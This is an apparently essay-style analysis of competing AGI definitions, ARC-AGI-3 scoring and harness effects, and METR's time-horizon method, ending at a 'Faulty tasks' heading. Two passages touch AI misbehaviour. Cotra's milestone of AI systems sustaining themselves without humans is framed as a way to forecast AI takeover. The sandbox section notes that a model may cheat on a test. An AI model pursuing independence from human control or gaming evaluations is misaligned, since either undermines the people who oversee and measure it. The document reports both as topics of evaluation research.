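*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most specific of these definitions. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its test covers ten domains adapted from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from about a century of test results. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a system that scores all 100 is AGI.

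| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Many of the tasks are easy for people. To test memory storage, for example, a tester might ask about the main conflict in a film the system watched last weekend. Both models scored zero on memory storage. Developers often compensate by giving a model a very long text to work from. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", meaning a strength that hides a weakness, and expect it to fail on work that builds up over days or weeks.

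They acknowledge that the total can mislead. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that it is an arithmetic mean, so a system with no lasting memory could still score 90. A geometric mean multiplies the scores, so GPT-5's zero for memory storage would make its total zero. Neither total is much use without the individual scores.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that fixing the ten domains in advance prevents anyone from dropping the awkward ones after seeing a model's results, but it also finds two gaps. The definition treats breadth as covering the domains, not transferring skills to novel conditions, and it doesn't specify whether performing well when prompted is enough.

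The project's website lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote the task descriptions so that other people could grade newer systems, though two graders could give the same system different totals.

### OpenAI: most economically valuable work

OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This is hard to check because "most" could mean most occupations, most hours worked or most wages paid, and the definition doesn't specify whether physical work counts. If it does, a system that runs only on computers would have to outperform humans at enough other work to offset all the nursing, building and cooking it can't do.

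OpenAI's definition also measures economic performance rather than intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone has generated billions of dollars without being generally intelligent. A system could also have every cognitive ability of an educated adult and still not outperform specialists at their own jobs. Someone forecasting unemployment might still reasonably prefer OpenAI's definition.

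### The argument in *Nature* that AGI is here

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks answer yes. They informally define a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, then reject some requirements they consider unreasonable. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, lists these as perfection and mastery of every subject (neither of which any person achieves), a human-like way of thinking, and superintelligence.

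Chen and his co-authors argue by inference to the best explanation that language models have general intelligence. People can't look inside one another's heads, so they judge intelligence from conversation, behaviour and problem-solving. No single test is decisive, but the evidence accumulates. Chen's group sorts it into three tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold-medal performance at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier consists of revolutionary discoveries, which very few humans make. The group judges that language models had already passed the first two tiers, and concludes that if individual people have general intelligence, the models do too.

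No individual can do every job, which is a good argument against demanding perfection from a machine. The argument is weaker on learning, because an ordinary person can learn a great many jobs. Someone who starts work at a café will know the suppliers, the regulars and the quirks of the coffee machine within a month. A fair comparison with an individual person should include this ability to learn, and GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage suggests that a system can give expert answers without it.

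### Objections to the *Nature* argument

Chen and his co-authors anticipate and answer several objections. The philosophy site Daily Nous quotes many of these answers in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, where readers, including several philosophers, criticize them.

One objection to calling language models generally intelligent is that they need vast amounts of text to learn, while children learn concepts from a few examples. Chen and his co-authors answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays just as well as one who took a single year. But on Chollet's definition, the faster learner is more intelligent if both started with the same knowledge, so the answer works only for those who define intelligence as skill. Legg and Hutter also distinguish skill from intelligence. In their discussion of older definitions, they attribute the ability to solve a hard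 problem immediately to experience rather than intelligence.

Another objection is that AI systems have no body. The reply is that people would call an alien intelligent even if they knew it only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. The commenter Daniel Story notes that the informal definition is about what humans can do, so it seems inconsistent to dismiss human motor skills as an anthropocentric requirement. The definition could avoid this by excluding motor skills from "cognitive tasks", as Hendrycks and colleagues do explicitly. Another commenter, Will Conner, suggests that the body matters because it provides feedback from the world. An agent in a sandbox also gets feedback, such as the error message when its script crashes, so this version of the objection applies much less to agents than to chatbots.

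Chen and his co-authors accept that models typically act only when a user starts a task, but they don't think general intelligence requires a system to have its own goals. They compare models to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be intelligent even if it answered only when asked. Conner replies that general intelligence may require forming new goals in new situations, and that Chen and his co-authors assume it doesn't when they use the oracle example. Both positions are coherent. The book that popularized the term AGI mentioned autonomous self-control, which supports Conner's view of what "AGI" originally meant but doesn't show that a system without its own goals can't be generally intelligent. *Turing cycles* (2026), another reply, objects that the *Nature* comment switches between "general intelligence" and "AGI", a distinction that matters here.

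Models hallucinate, meaning they state falsehoods confidently. One argument is that this doesn't disqualify them from general intelligence, because people also have false memories and biases. That is a sound reply to the demand for perfection, but one commenter adds that a human professor can usually tell you which topics they are shaky on. Evaluators can test whether a model can do the same by comparing its stated confidence with its actual errors.

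The philosopher Tim Maudlin raises the most fundamental objection. In principle, a gigantic look-up table of inputs and outputs could pass any typed test, yet nobody would call it intelligent. Intelligent behaviour therefore doesn't prove intelligence, and anyone inferring the best explanation for it should also consider how the system came about. He is right about both, but the example is less helpful for explaining what current models do. A table can contain only answers that someone put there, so a model's success on problems written after its training counts against explaining its answers this way. Maudlin also says language models show that an unintelligent system can produce mostly good answers, but this assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

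### "Rumors of AGI's arrival"

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied to the comment in *Nature* and published a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence across many environments, including new ones, and that high benchmark scores are poor evidence of this. Developers can train on the benchmarks or on similar data, and very different processes can produce the same answers. Pigeons, for example, can learn to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, even ones they've never seen, but that doesn't show flexible reasoning.

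Their strongest evidence comes from comparing how people and models rated the reliability of news sources. The two often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident ratings even when the input included a warning about the uncertainty. A test of final ratings alone would have missed this difference. They also cite medical tests in which models stayed accurate when key information was missing, which suggests that they weren't using it, and became unstable after small changes to the questions. These experiments are worth repeating on newer models, but we can't assume the results apply to Astra.

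The reply's mathematical example is less convincing now than when it was written. The reply dismisses AI solutions to some of Paul Erdős's open problems, partly because some of these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than deep. OpenAI has since disclosed a proposed solution, produced by an internal model, to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which is both well known and deep. This also weakens the claim that models struggle with long chains of reasoning. It doesn't show that the model is generally intelligent, since a system could be brilliant at mathematics and poor at much else.

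The economic evidence is not very relevant to whether AI systems are generally intelligent. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite an estimate that AI automation would raise total factor productivity, a measure of how efficiently an economy uses labour and capital, by at most 0.66% over ten years. Adoption, prices and regulation all affect such a figure, and a generally intelligent system that nobody had deployed would not raise productivity.

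The older definitions they cite also support their case less than they suggest. Legg and Hutter's definition depends entirely on how much reward an agent earns and places no limits on how the agent works inside, so it can't support the argument that behaviour is insufficient evidence. They also cite Hendrycks and colleagues, a group that included Marcus, as requiring dependable generalization beyond curated benchmarks. That group does recommend rephrasing questions to catch models that have memorized the answers, but its score mainly measures how many domains a system covers.

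The demand for tests under changed conditions still stands. Chen and his co-authors rely on the breadth of the models' successes, and the obvious way to challenge that evidence is to alter the tasks slightly and see whether the models still succeed.

### Cotra's case against "we already have AGI"

Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, rejected the claim about Claude Opus 4.5 at the start of 2026. She didn't think the model met OpenAI's definition, because people could still do useful cognitive work that it could not, such as running a vending machine at a profit. She thought it failed at such work partly because it didn't learn on the job and lacked flexible long-term memory, and she doubted that better prompts or software around the model would fix this.

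The vending machine example covers only one model, and a later model could easily overturn it. The diagnosis is harder to refute, because that would require showing a model improving at a job over weeks. It also matches the score of zero that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 for memory storage.

Cotra considers the term AGI too vague to argue over and doesn't much mind if people apply it to current systems. She proposes a different milestone, a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems that could keep themselves running and go on making copies if every human suddenly died. They would have to maintain power stations, mine quartz and manufacture chips. She thought AI systems might reach this milestone within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

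This is much easier to recognize than AGI, and it suits her purpose of forecasting whether AI could take over the world. As a test of general intelligence, it is far too strict, because no individual person could run a chip industry. Passing it also depends on how many robots people have built, so a system could have all the necessary abilities and still fail.

### GPT-6 Astra under each definition

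The AGI Society compared Astra with proposed tests of general intelligence on 10 September 2026, a week after the model's launch. It found no generally accepted test and noted that Astra had not been tested on some of the proposed dimensions. For two of the oldest proposals, Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test (which requires a machine to create something its designers can't account for), the comparison gives only "prior GPT evidence". Those results come from earlier models, though Astra would probably do at least as well.

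In the table below, "not measured" means that the published results don't settle the question.

| Definition or milestone | What it requires | Astra | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | No threshold | Not measured | The exact score is incomputable, and Astra has no published approximation |
| Chollet | No threshold | Not measured | ARC-AGI-3 tests learning in one family of games |
| DeepMind's "Competent AGI" | 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks | Not measured | Most published comparisons are with other AI models |
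| Hendrycks and colleagues | 100 points across ten domains | Not measured | Their latest score is for GPT-5 |
| OpenAI | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Not measured | The launch materials left out GDPval, and other work scores don't cover most of the economy |
| Chen and his co-authors | Strong performance across many domains, without perfection | Yes | They judged that weaker models already qualified |
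| Cotra's milestone | A self-sufficient AI population | No | People still build and maintain the hardware |

Some of the unmeasured entries can be partly inferred. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics under the ten-domain definition, so Astra's FrontierMath score can't add any points to GPT-5's total, and better reasoning could add at most three. Of the 43 points GPT-5 lacked, 29 were in speed and the three kinds of memory, and Astra's headline launch results provide little evidence about those.

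The evidence is mixed on whether Astra meets OpenAI's definition. The AGI Society cites Astra's scores of 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, along with its lower score on AutomationBench. These percentages don't show whether Astra outperforms people, because a professional might score 30% or 95% on the same tasks.

### The Marcus–Brundage tasks

The ten tasks come from a bet about AI at the end of 2027. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage say they would both regard success on eight as strong evidence of generality. A panel of judges decides the outcome. Each task can use roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, and the AI can be partly tailored to it, but ten completely separate systems wouldn't count.

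| Task, shortened | Closest published evidence for Astra | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists | None among the launch results | Not measured |
| Answer questions about a new novel beyond its literal text | None among the launch results | Not measured |
| Write engaging obituaries without invented facts | None among the launch results | Not measured |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | ARC-AGI-3, which uses purpose-built puzzle games | Not measured |
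| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Praise from Harvey, without numbers | Not measured |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description | Terminal-Bench 4.0, a different test | Not measured |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | None among the launch results | Not measured |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | None among the launch results | Not measured |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries | The Navier–Stokes proof, but by another model | Not measured |
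| Formalize arbitrary mathematical proofs | Formalized the Navier–Stokes proof | Not measured |

Astra comes closest on the last task. Its formalization of the Navier–Stokes proof is evidence that it can formalize at least one proof, but the clarified terms of the bet require success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The bet allows more than one system, so the judges might also count the internal model's discovery, though that wouldn't be Astra's achievement.

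Marcus and Brundage describe four of the tasks as things one might expect of ordinary adults, two as expert work, and four as the limit of what the most proficient humans can do. A system that completed the first six would still need two of the hardest four to reach eight, so scoring below eight wouldn't show that it lacks general intelligence.

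## How a test in an unfamiliar closed world works: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of 135 small computer games that come without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026 to measure how efficiently a player learns something unfamiliar, which is how the foundation's co-founder François Chollet defines intelligence. The best AI models scored below 1% at the time. By November one had scored 100%, but only with software that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next.

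### What the player sees and does

Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, according to ARC Prize's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player can press one of five keys, undo the last move or click on a cell, though a game may accept only some of these actions. Nothing on the grid changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. A model learns from its prompt that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win and that it should reply with its next action. The prompt doesn't explain what the actions do or what counts as winning.

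The first screen of an invented game shows a blue square, some grey walls, a white ring and an orange bar along the bottom. A good player might approach it like this.

1. The player tries each key. Four of them move the blue square and the fifth does nothing visible. The orange bar gets shorter with every press.
2. The player concludes that grey cells block the square and that the bar shows how many moves are left.
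3. The ring is the only object without an obvious function, so the player guesses that the square has to reach it.
4. The player works out the shortest route and follows it. If the level ends, the guess was right. If nothing happens, the player needs a new theory and has fewer moves left to test it.

ARC Prize calls the abilities behind these steps exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. Every game has at least six levels, and the 25 public games have 183 in total, according to *Schema* (2026), a paper about an agent that plays them. The first level is an easy tutorial. Later levels combine the rules from earlier ones, so a player who forgets what the orange bar meant will probably run out of moves.

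### Keeping the games unfamiliar

ARC Prize set up its own studio to make the games. The games require only the kind of knowledge that small children have, such as that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some things pursue goals. They contain no letters, numbers, recognizable pictures or conventions such as green for "go", so a model gains little from having been trained on most of the internet.

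The games also have to differ from one another. The studio checked whether one program could solve two games and still be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar. Developers ran players that pressed buttons at random, and aimed for levels that such a player would win no more than once in 10,000 tries. Tutorial levels can be easier. A random player wins the first level of the game ls20 once in 355 tries.

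| Task set | Games | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Anyone can play them, and they show how the benchmark works |
| Semi-private | 55 | ARC Prize tests commercial models on them |
| Fully private | 55 | ARC Prize uses them in its annual competition |

The public games are easier than the others, and ARC Prize keeps scores on them off its official leaderboard. To show how little such a score can mean, it released a program that gets 100% on every public game by replaying a human's moves. The other two sets use many different game mechanics, so practice on the public games should help less. There is still a small risk that the semi-private games will leak, because they pass through the servers of the companies whose models ARC Prize tests.

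### A baseline from about 500 people

ARC Prize paid members of the public to play candidate games at a testing centre in San Francisco. The technical report lists 486 participants and 2,893 attempts, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 458 participants. Participants received $115–140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. Nobody had seen the games before. Each person got one attempt at a game and was prompted to wrap up after 20 minutes. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them completed every level.

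The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. If the number of people is even, ARC Prize takes the higher of the two middle values. If four people needed 22, 26, 30 and 41 actions, for example, the baseline would be 30. The baseline was originally the second-best player's count, but in at least one level a lucky early choice could matter more than good reasoning under that rule.

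This baseline is more demanding than a median of everyone who tried would be, because it leaves out people who got stuck on a level. But the selection of games favours people, because ARC Prize revised or dropped any game that its testers found too hard. The benchmark can therefore reveal games that people can learn and AI systems can't, but not the reverse.

### From actions to a score

ARC Prize calls its score Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE, pronounced "ray"). An action is a move that the player submits to the game. Reasoning, calculations and the use of tools outside the game don't count. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives these rules:

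- **Level score:** *S* = min(1.15, (*h* / *a*)²), where *h* is the human baseline and *a* is the number of actions the AI took. A level it didn't complete scores 0.
- **Game score:** the average of the level scores, with level 1 counting once, level 2 twice, level 3 three times and so on. The game score can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the AI completed.
- **Total score:** the plain average of all the game scores.

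(The technical report prints the formula with the 1.15 inside the square, which would allow a level score of 132%, but its text also gives 115% as the maximum.)

If the baseline for a level is 30 actions and the AI takes 40, its score is (30/40)², or about 56%. It would get 25% with 60 actions and 100% with 30. With 20 actions the formula gives 225%, but the score is capped at 115%. ARC Prize squares the ratio so that a player who needs twice as many actions as a person gets less than 50%.

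Suppose the AI matches the baseline on the first four levels of a six-level game, takes twice as many actions on the fifth and never completes the sixth. The weights add up to 21. The first four levels contribute 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 points, the fifth contributes 5 × 0.25 = 1.25, and the game score is 11.25/21, or about 54%. Failing the last level lowered the score by about 29 percentage points.

To save money, the technical report also limits an AI to five times the human median number of actions on each level. An AI that completes a level right at the limit scores only about 4% for it, so ending the run there has little effect on the score.

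### Why the average tester scored about 48%

ARC Prize describes its games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two of the people who tried each game finished it. The average tester can still score well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public set.

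ARC Prize's figures for the public games add up to 342 attempts, and people completed every level in 145 of them (42%). All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35. Many people who didn't finish a game still completed most of its levels. Four people completed eight of bp35's nine levels, for example, which allows a score of up to 80%. People who finished a game could also score below 100% if they used more actions than the baseline. Partial credit and extra actions could together easily produce an average of about 48%.

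An AI that scores 100% has therefore done much better than the average tester. It has finished every game, including those that most people gave up on, and has generally used no more actions than the people who succeeded.

### Results in 2026

ARC Prize tests commercial models in two harnesses. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard harness carries forward notes the model selects. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, so that the model can build on earlier work. It does this with features supplied by the model's developer.

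| Model and month (2026) | Task set | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March | Semi-private | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | Semi-private | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Semi-private | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October | Semi-private | 49.8% | 97.5% |
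| Claude Fable 5.2, November | Semi-private | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | Semi-private | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude Opus 5 held the record for about six weeks. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model completed five public games that no model had beaten. The standard-harness scores for the last three models come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2 without naming the harness, but it must be the Provider Adapter, since the model scored 81.2% in the other harness.

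The choice of harness can reverse a ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the standard harness but loses to it by two in the Provider Adapter.

Not every recent model does well. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, the previous test in the series, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC-AGI-2 consists of static puzzles with worked examples, so a model can be good at inferring a rule from examples and still score very low when it has to find the examples for itself.

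### Why memory matters so much

A language model doesn't remember earlier requests, so it answers each one using only what it learned in training and what the harness sends it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined how earlier models failed. OpenAI later went through some of GPT-5.6 Sol's games and found two problems with what the standard harness was sending.

The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to interpret the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the history once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the history could hold only about 42 screens, while a person needs about 50 actions for the sixth level of the game vc33 alone.

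OpenAI then switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarizes a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI gives a score only for the two settings together, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

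The public games are online, so the model may have seen them in training. But it would have had that knowledge under both settings, so the difference between the two scores is still good evidence that memory matters. The semi-private games provide even stronger evidence. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on them in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it replies.

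| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, standard harness | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

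In the Provider Adapter, the effort setting makes little difference to the score. Failing one of the 55 games completely would lower the score by 1.8 points, so the whole range from 96.7% to 99.9% is smaller than the effect of failing two games. I wouldn't treat "high" beating "max" as meaningful.

Reasoning effort matters a lot in the standard harness, but Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort (35.2%) as with low effort (17.5%). ARC Prize doesn't explain this. At "none", the model may reason in its visible replies, which the harness keeps, while at "low" it may reason in hidden text that is then lost. If so, its notes should be fuller at "none" than at "low", which ARC Prize could check in its recordings of the games.

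Systems built for ARC Prize's competition also rely on written memory. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that runs an openly available language model on a single graphics card, without internet access. Its agents test a theory with a few moves at a time, then record confirmed rules, rejected theories and reusable scripts in files that remain available when the conversation grows too long. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder attributes such scores to many design and training choices working together, of which memory is only one.

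### The case for each harness

ARC Prize wants its score to measure the intelligence of the model, not of the people who designed the software around it, called a harness. It hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tested them on all the public games. In a variant of the game tr87, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1%. In the game bp35, the model scored 0.0% with or without that harness. ARC Prize concluded that a specially engineered harness can help greatly with some games and not at all with others, so it is a poor way to measure general ability.

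According to The Decoder, ARC Prize responded to OpenAI's experiment by saying that it uses a minimal harness partly because the harness is the same for every company's model. The foundation also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with this harness, deciding for itself what to write down.

OpenAI argues that a benchmark always measures a model together with its settings, so evaluators should choose the settings people actually use. It trains its models to reason privately and to keep that reasoning as a conversation continues, and they run this way in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. If a harness deletes the reasoning, it tests the model under conditions OpenAI didn't train it for.

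I think OpenAI is right that the low scores partly reflected the harness. The Duke example isn't evidence against using retained reasoning or compaction, because neither setting contains a strategy for any game. The human testers also remembered their thoughts between moves, so a test that preserves the model's reasoning is closer to theirs in that respect. A common harness may favour models that write more in their visible replies, so it isn't necessarily neutral.

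The standard harness is still useful because it lets researchers read the model's notes, whereas even ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that OpenAI's system preserves. It also avoids the question of whether one company's memory features are better than another's. The Provider Adapter score is more relevant to someone choosing a model for an agent that will run with those features, while the standard score shows which model does best with only its own notes. Since September, ARC Prize has had a policy of reporting both scores, with labels.

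### Why 99.9% against 7.8% is not a valid comparison

The scores that spread after Astra's launch were 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two models were tested with different harnesses. The Next Web admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had printed both scores without mentioning the harnesses.

In the standard harness, scores on the semi-private games rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, which is still a very large gain. The Provider Adapter raised Astra's score further, from 62.7% to 99.9%.

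Comparing the two models in the Provider Adapter would require GPT-5.6 Sol's score there on the semi-private games. The 38.3% from OpenAI's experiment can't be used instead, because it comes from the easier public set. But it suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol would have scored well above 7.8% with its reasoning preserved, so the difference between the models in that harness is probably smaller than in the popular comparison.

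### How Astra played

At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize was surprised to find that once a leading model understands a game's rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. It had expected an AI to need more exploration than a person, even in games the AI could solve. The score reflects little of Astra's lead, because a level reaches the 115% cap once a player uses about 7% fewer actions than the baseline.

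Although Astra used fewer actions, its maximum-effort run cost about $315 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Astra could also do any amount of reasoning between moves without losing points. It did need less experience of the game, which is what the benchmark was meant to measure.

Astra's notes partly show how it did this. In the game s5i5, the player lengthens, shortens and rotates coloured parts. Astra wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a sequence of changes to the parts in colours 8 and 10. Another note, "9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)", lists where to click for each operation. In a different game, Astra tracked the turn number, its position, the direction it was facing and whether it was carrying anything. ARC Prize describes this notation as an algebraic shorthand that Astra made up as it went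 along.

Other models have done something similar. Claude Opus 5 had already translated games into algebraic notation in July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, though ARC Prize found Astra's notes unusually precise and compact. Such notes are useful evidence because a score alone doesn't show how a player won, and a player that had stumbled on the winning moves wouldn't need a list of controls and what they do.

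ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code in a sandbox. In tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs to handle combat, predict the patrols, and check its predictions against what happened on the screen. The human testers had no such tools, so these runs show what Astra and its software can do together and shouldn't be compared with the human baseline.

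### What the result supports

Astra's results are strong evidence that it can quickly learn the rules of a new, self-contained world. ARC Prize kept the test games off the web, random play almost never wins them, and the low action counts leave little room for trial and error. Another possible explanation is training on a huge number of home-made games in the same style, which a developer could do without seeing the test games. ARC Prize warns that this would raise scores without improving the model at anything else.

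Even for a system without such training, the games test only a small part of what ARC Prize means by AGI, which is the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In the games, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so one try can be enough to find out what a button does. A café owner who changes the menu and loses customers, by contrast, can't be sure that the menu was to blame. Each level also has a fixed goal, and the game confirms success by moving on to the next level, a kind of signal that many jobs lack.

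The games are also short. Successful human attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes, and players don't have to remember what they learned in one game for the next. Astra's score therefore doesn't show whether it could learn a job over several weeks, the kind of learning at which Cotra and Hendrycks's group found earlier models weakest.

ARC Prize said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score wouldn't be proof of AGI, so it is being consistent when it declines to call Astra AGI. But when it released the human data, it used the gap between people and AI as evidence that AGI hadn't arrived, writing, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." That gap has closed in the Provider Adapter, so anyone who still thinks AGI hasn't arrived needs a different argument, such as the lack of long-term learning.

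ARC Prize is working on a successor, ARC-AGI-4, for release in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, its tasks will require players to come up with new ideas, not just apply known ones.

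## How a sandbox test can give the wrong score

A sandbox test can give the wrong score even when the evaluator follows the procedure exactly. The model may cheat, or may have seen the answers in training. The tasks may be too easy to show the model's limits, or may measure something other than the ability the test is named after. Some of these faults raise the score and others lower it. METR's time horizon is a good example because METR publishes its method and has documented several of these faults.

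### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced METR's method for finding the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. It works like this:

1. METR pays skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and times them. In one of the shortest tasks, which takes three seconds, they pick out the one file of a certain type from a list of four. In a much longer one, they spend about eight hours speeding up a program that tests trading strategies.
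2. For each task, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people took one, two and four hours, this is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours.
3. The AI agent attempts each task several times, and software grades each attempt. METR converts partial scores into a pass or a fail, with a pass mark that represents human performance.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
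5. The time horizon is the point where this curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the formula

*p* = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

- *p* is the agent's chance of success.
- *t* is the time the task takes a person.
- *h* is the time horizon.
- β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

If *t* equals *h*, the two logarithms cancel and *p* is σ(0), or one half. METR knows *t* and the results of the attempts, and looks for the values of *h* and β that best fit them.

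Suppose a model attempts five tasks of each length, six times each.

| Human time | Successes out of 30 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 24 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 20 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 15 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 10 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 6 | 20% |

I chose these numbers to fit a curve with a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 1. With natural logarithms, the formula simplifies to *p* = *h* / (*h* + *t*), so the chance of success on an eight-hour task is 2 / (2 + 8), or 20%. The model's 80% horizon is 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizons of real models were between a sixth and a quarter of their 50% horizons.

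METR estimates the uncertainty in a model's horizon by drawing thousands of random samples of tasks and attempts from its data and calculating the horizon for each sample. In January 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with a 95% interval of 170 to 729 minutes.

A two-hour horizon means that a model is expected to succeed at about half of the tasks that take people two hours. It doesn't measure how long the model can work alone, because agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The model's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed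 results on the rest.

### Errors in the human times

Any error in the human times carries over to the horizon. If every task really takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon should be twice as long too.

METR ignores people's failed attempts when it calculates a task's length. METR (2026), in a note by one of the method's main authors, explains that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. But a person giving up after six hours is some evidence that the task takes longer than that, so ignoring failures probably makes hard tasks look too short. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that including failed attempts raises time horizons by 28–47%.

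Which people are timed matters even more. On a small set of tasks from METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The AI agents' success rates were in line with the contractors' times. An eight-hour horizon is therefore best understood as eight hours of a capable newcomer's work, and anyone who takes it to mean eight hours of an experienced employee's work will overestimate the model.

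Evaluators can reduce these errors by timing more people on each task, recording when the unsuccessful ones gave up, and stating how well each person knew the material. The trend over time is less sensitive to such errors than individual horizons. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3, but their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

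### Faulty tasks

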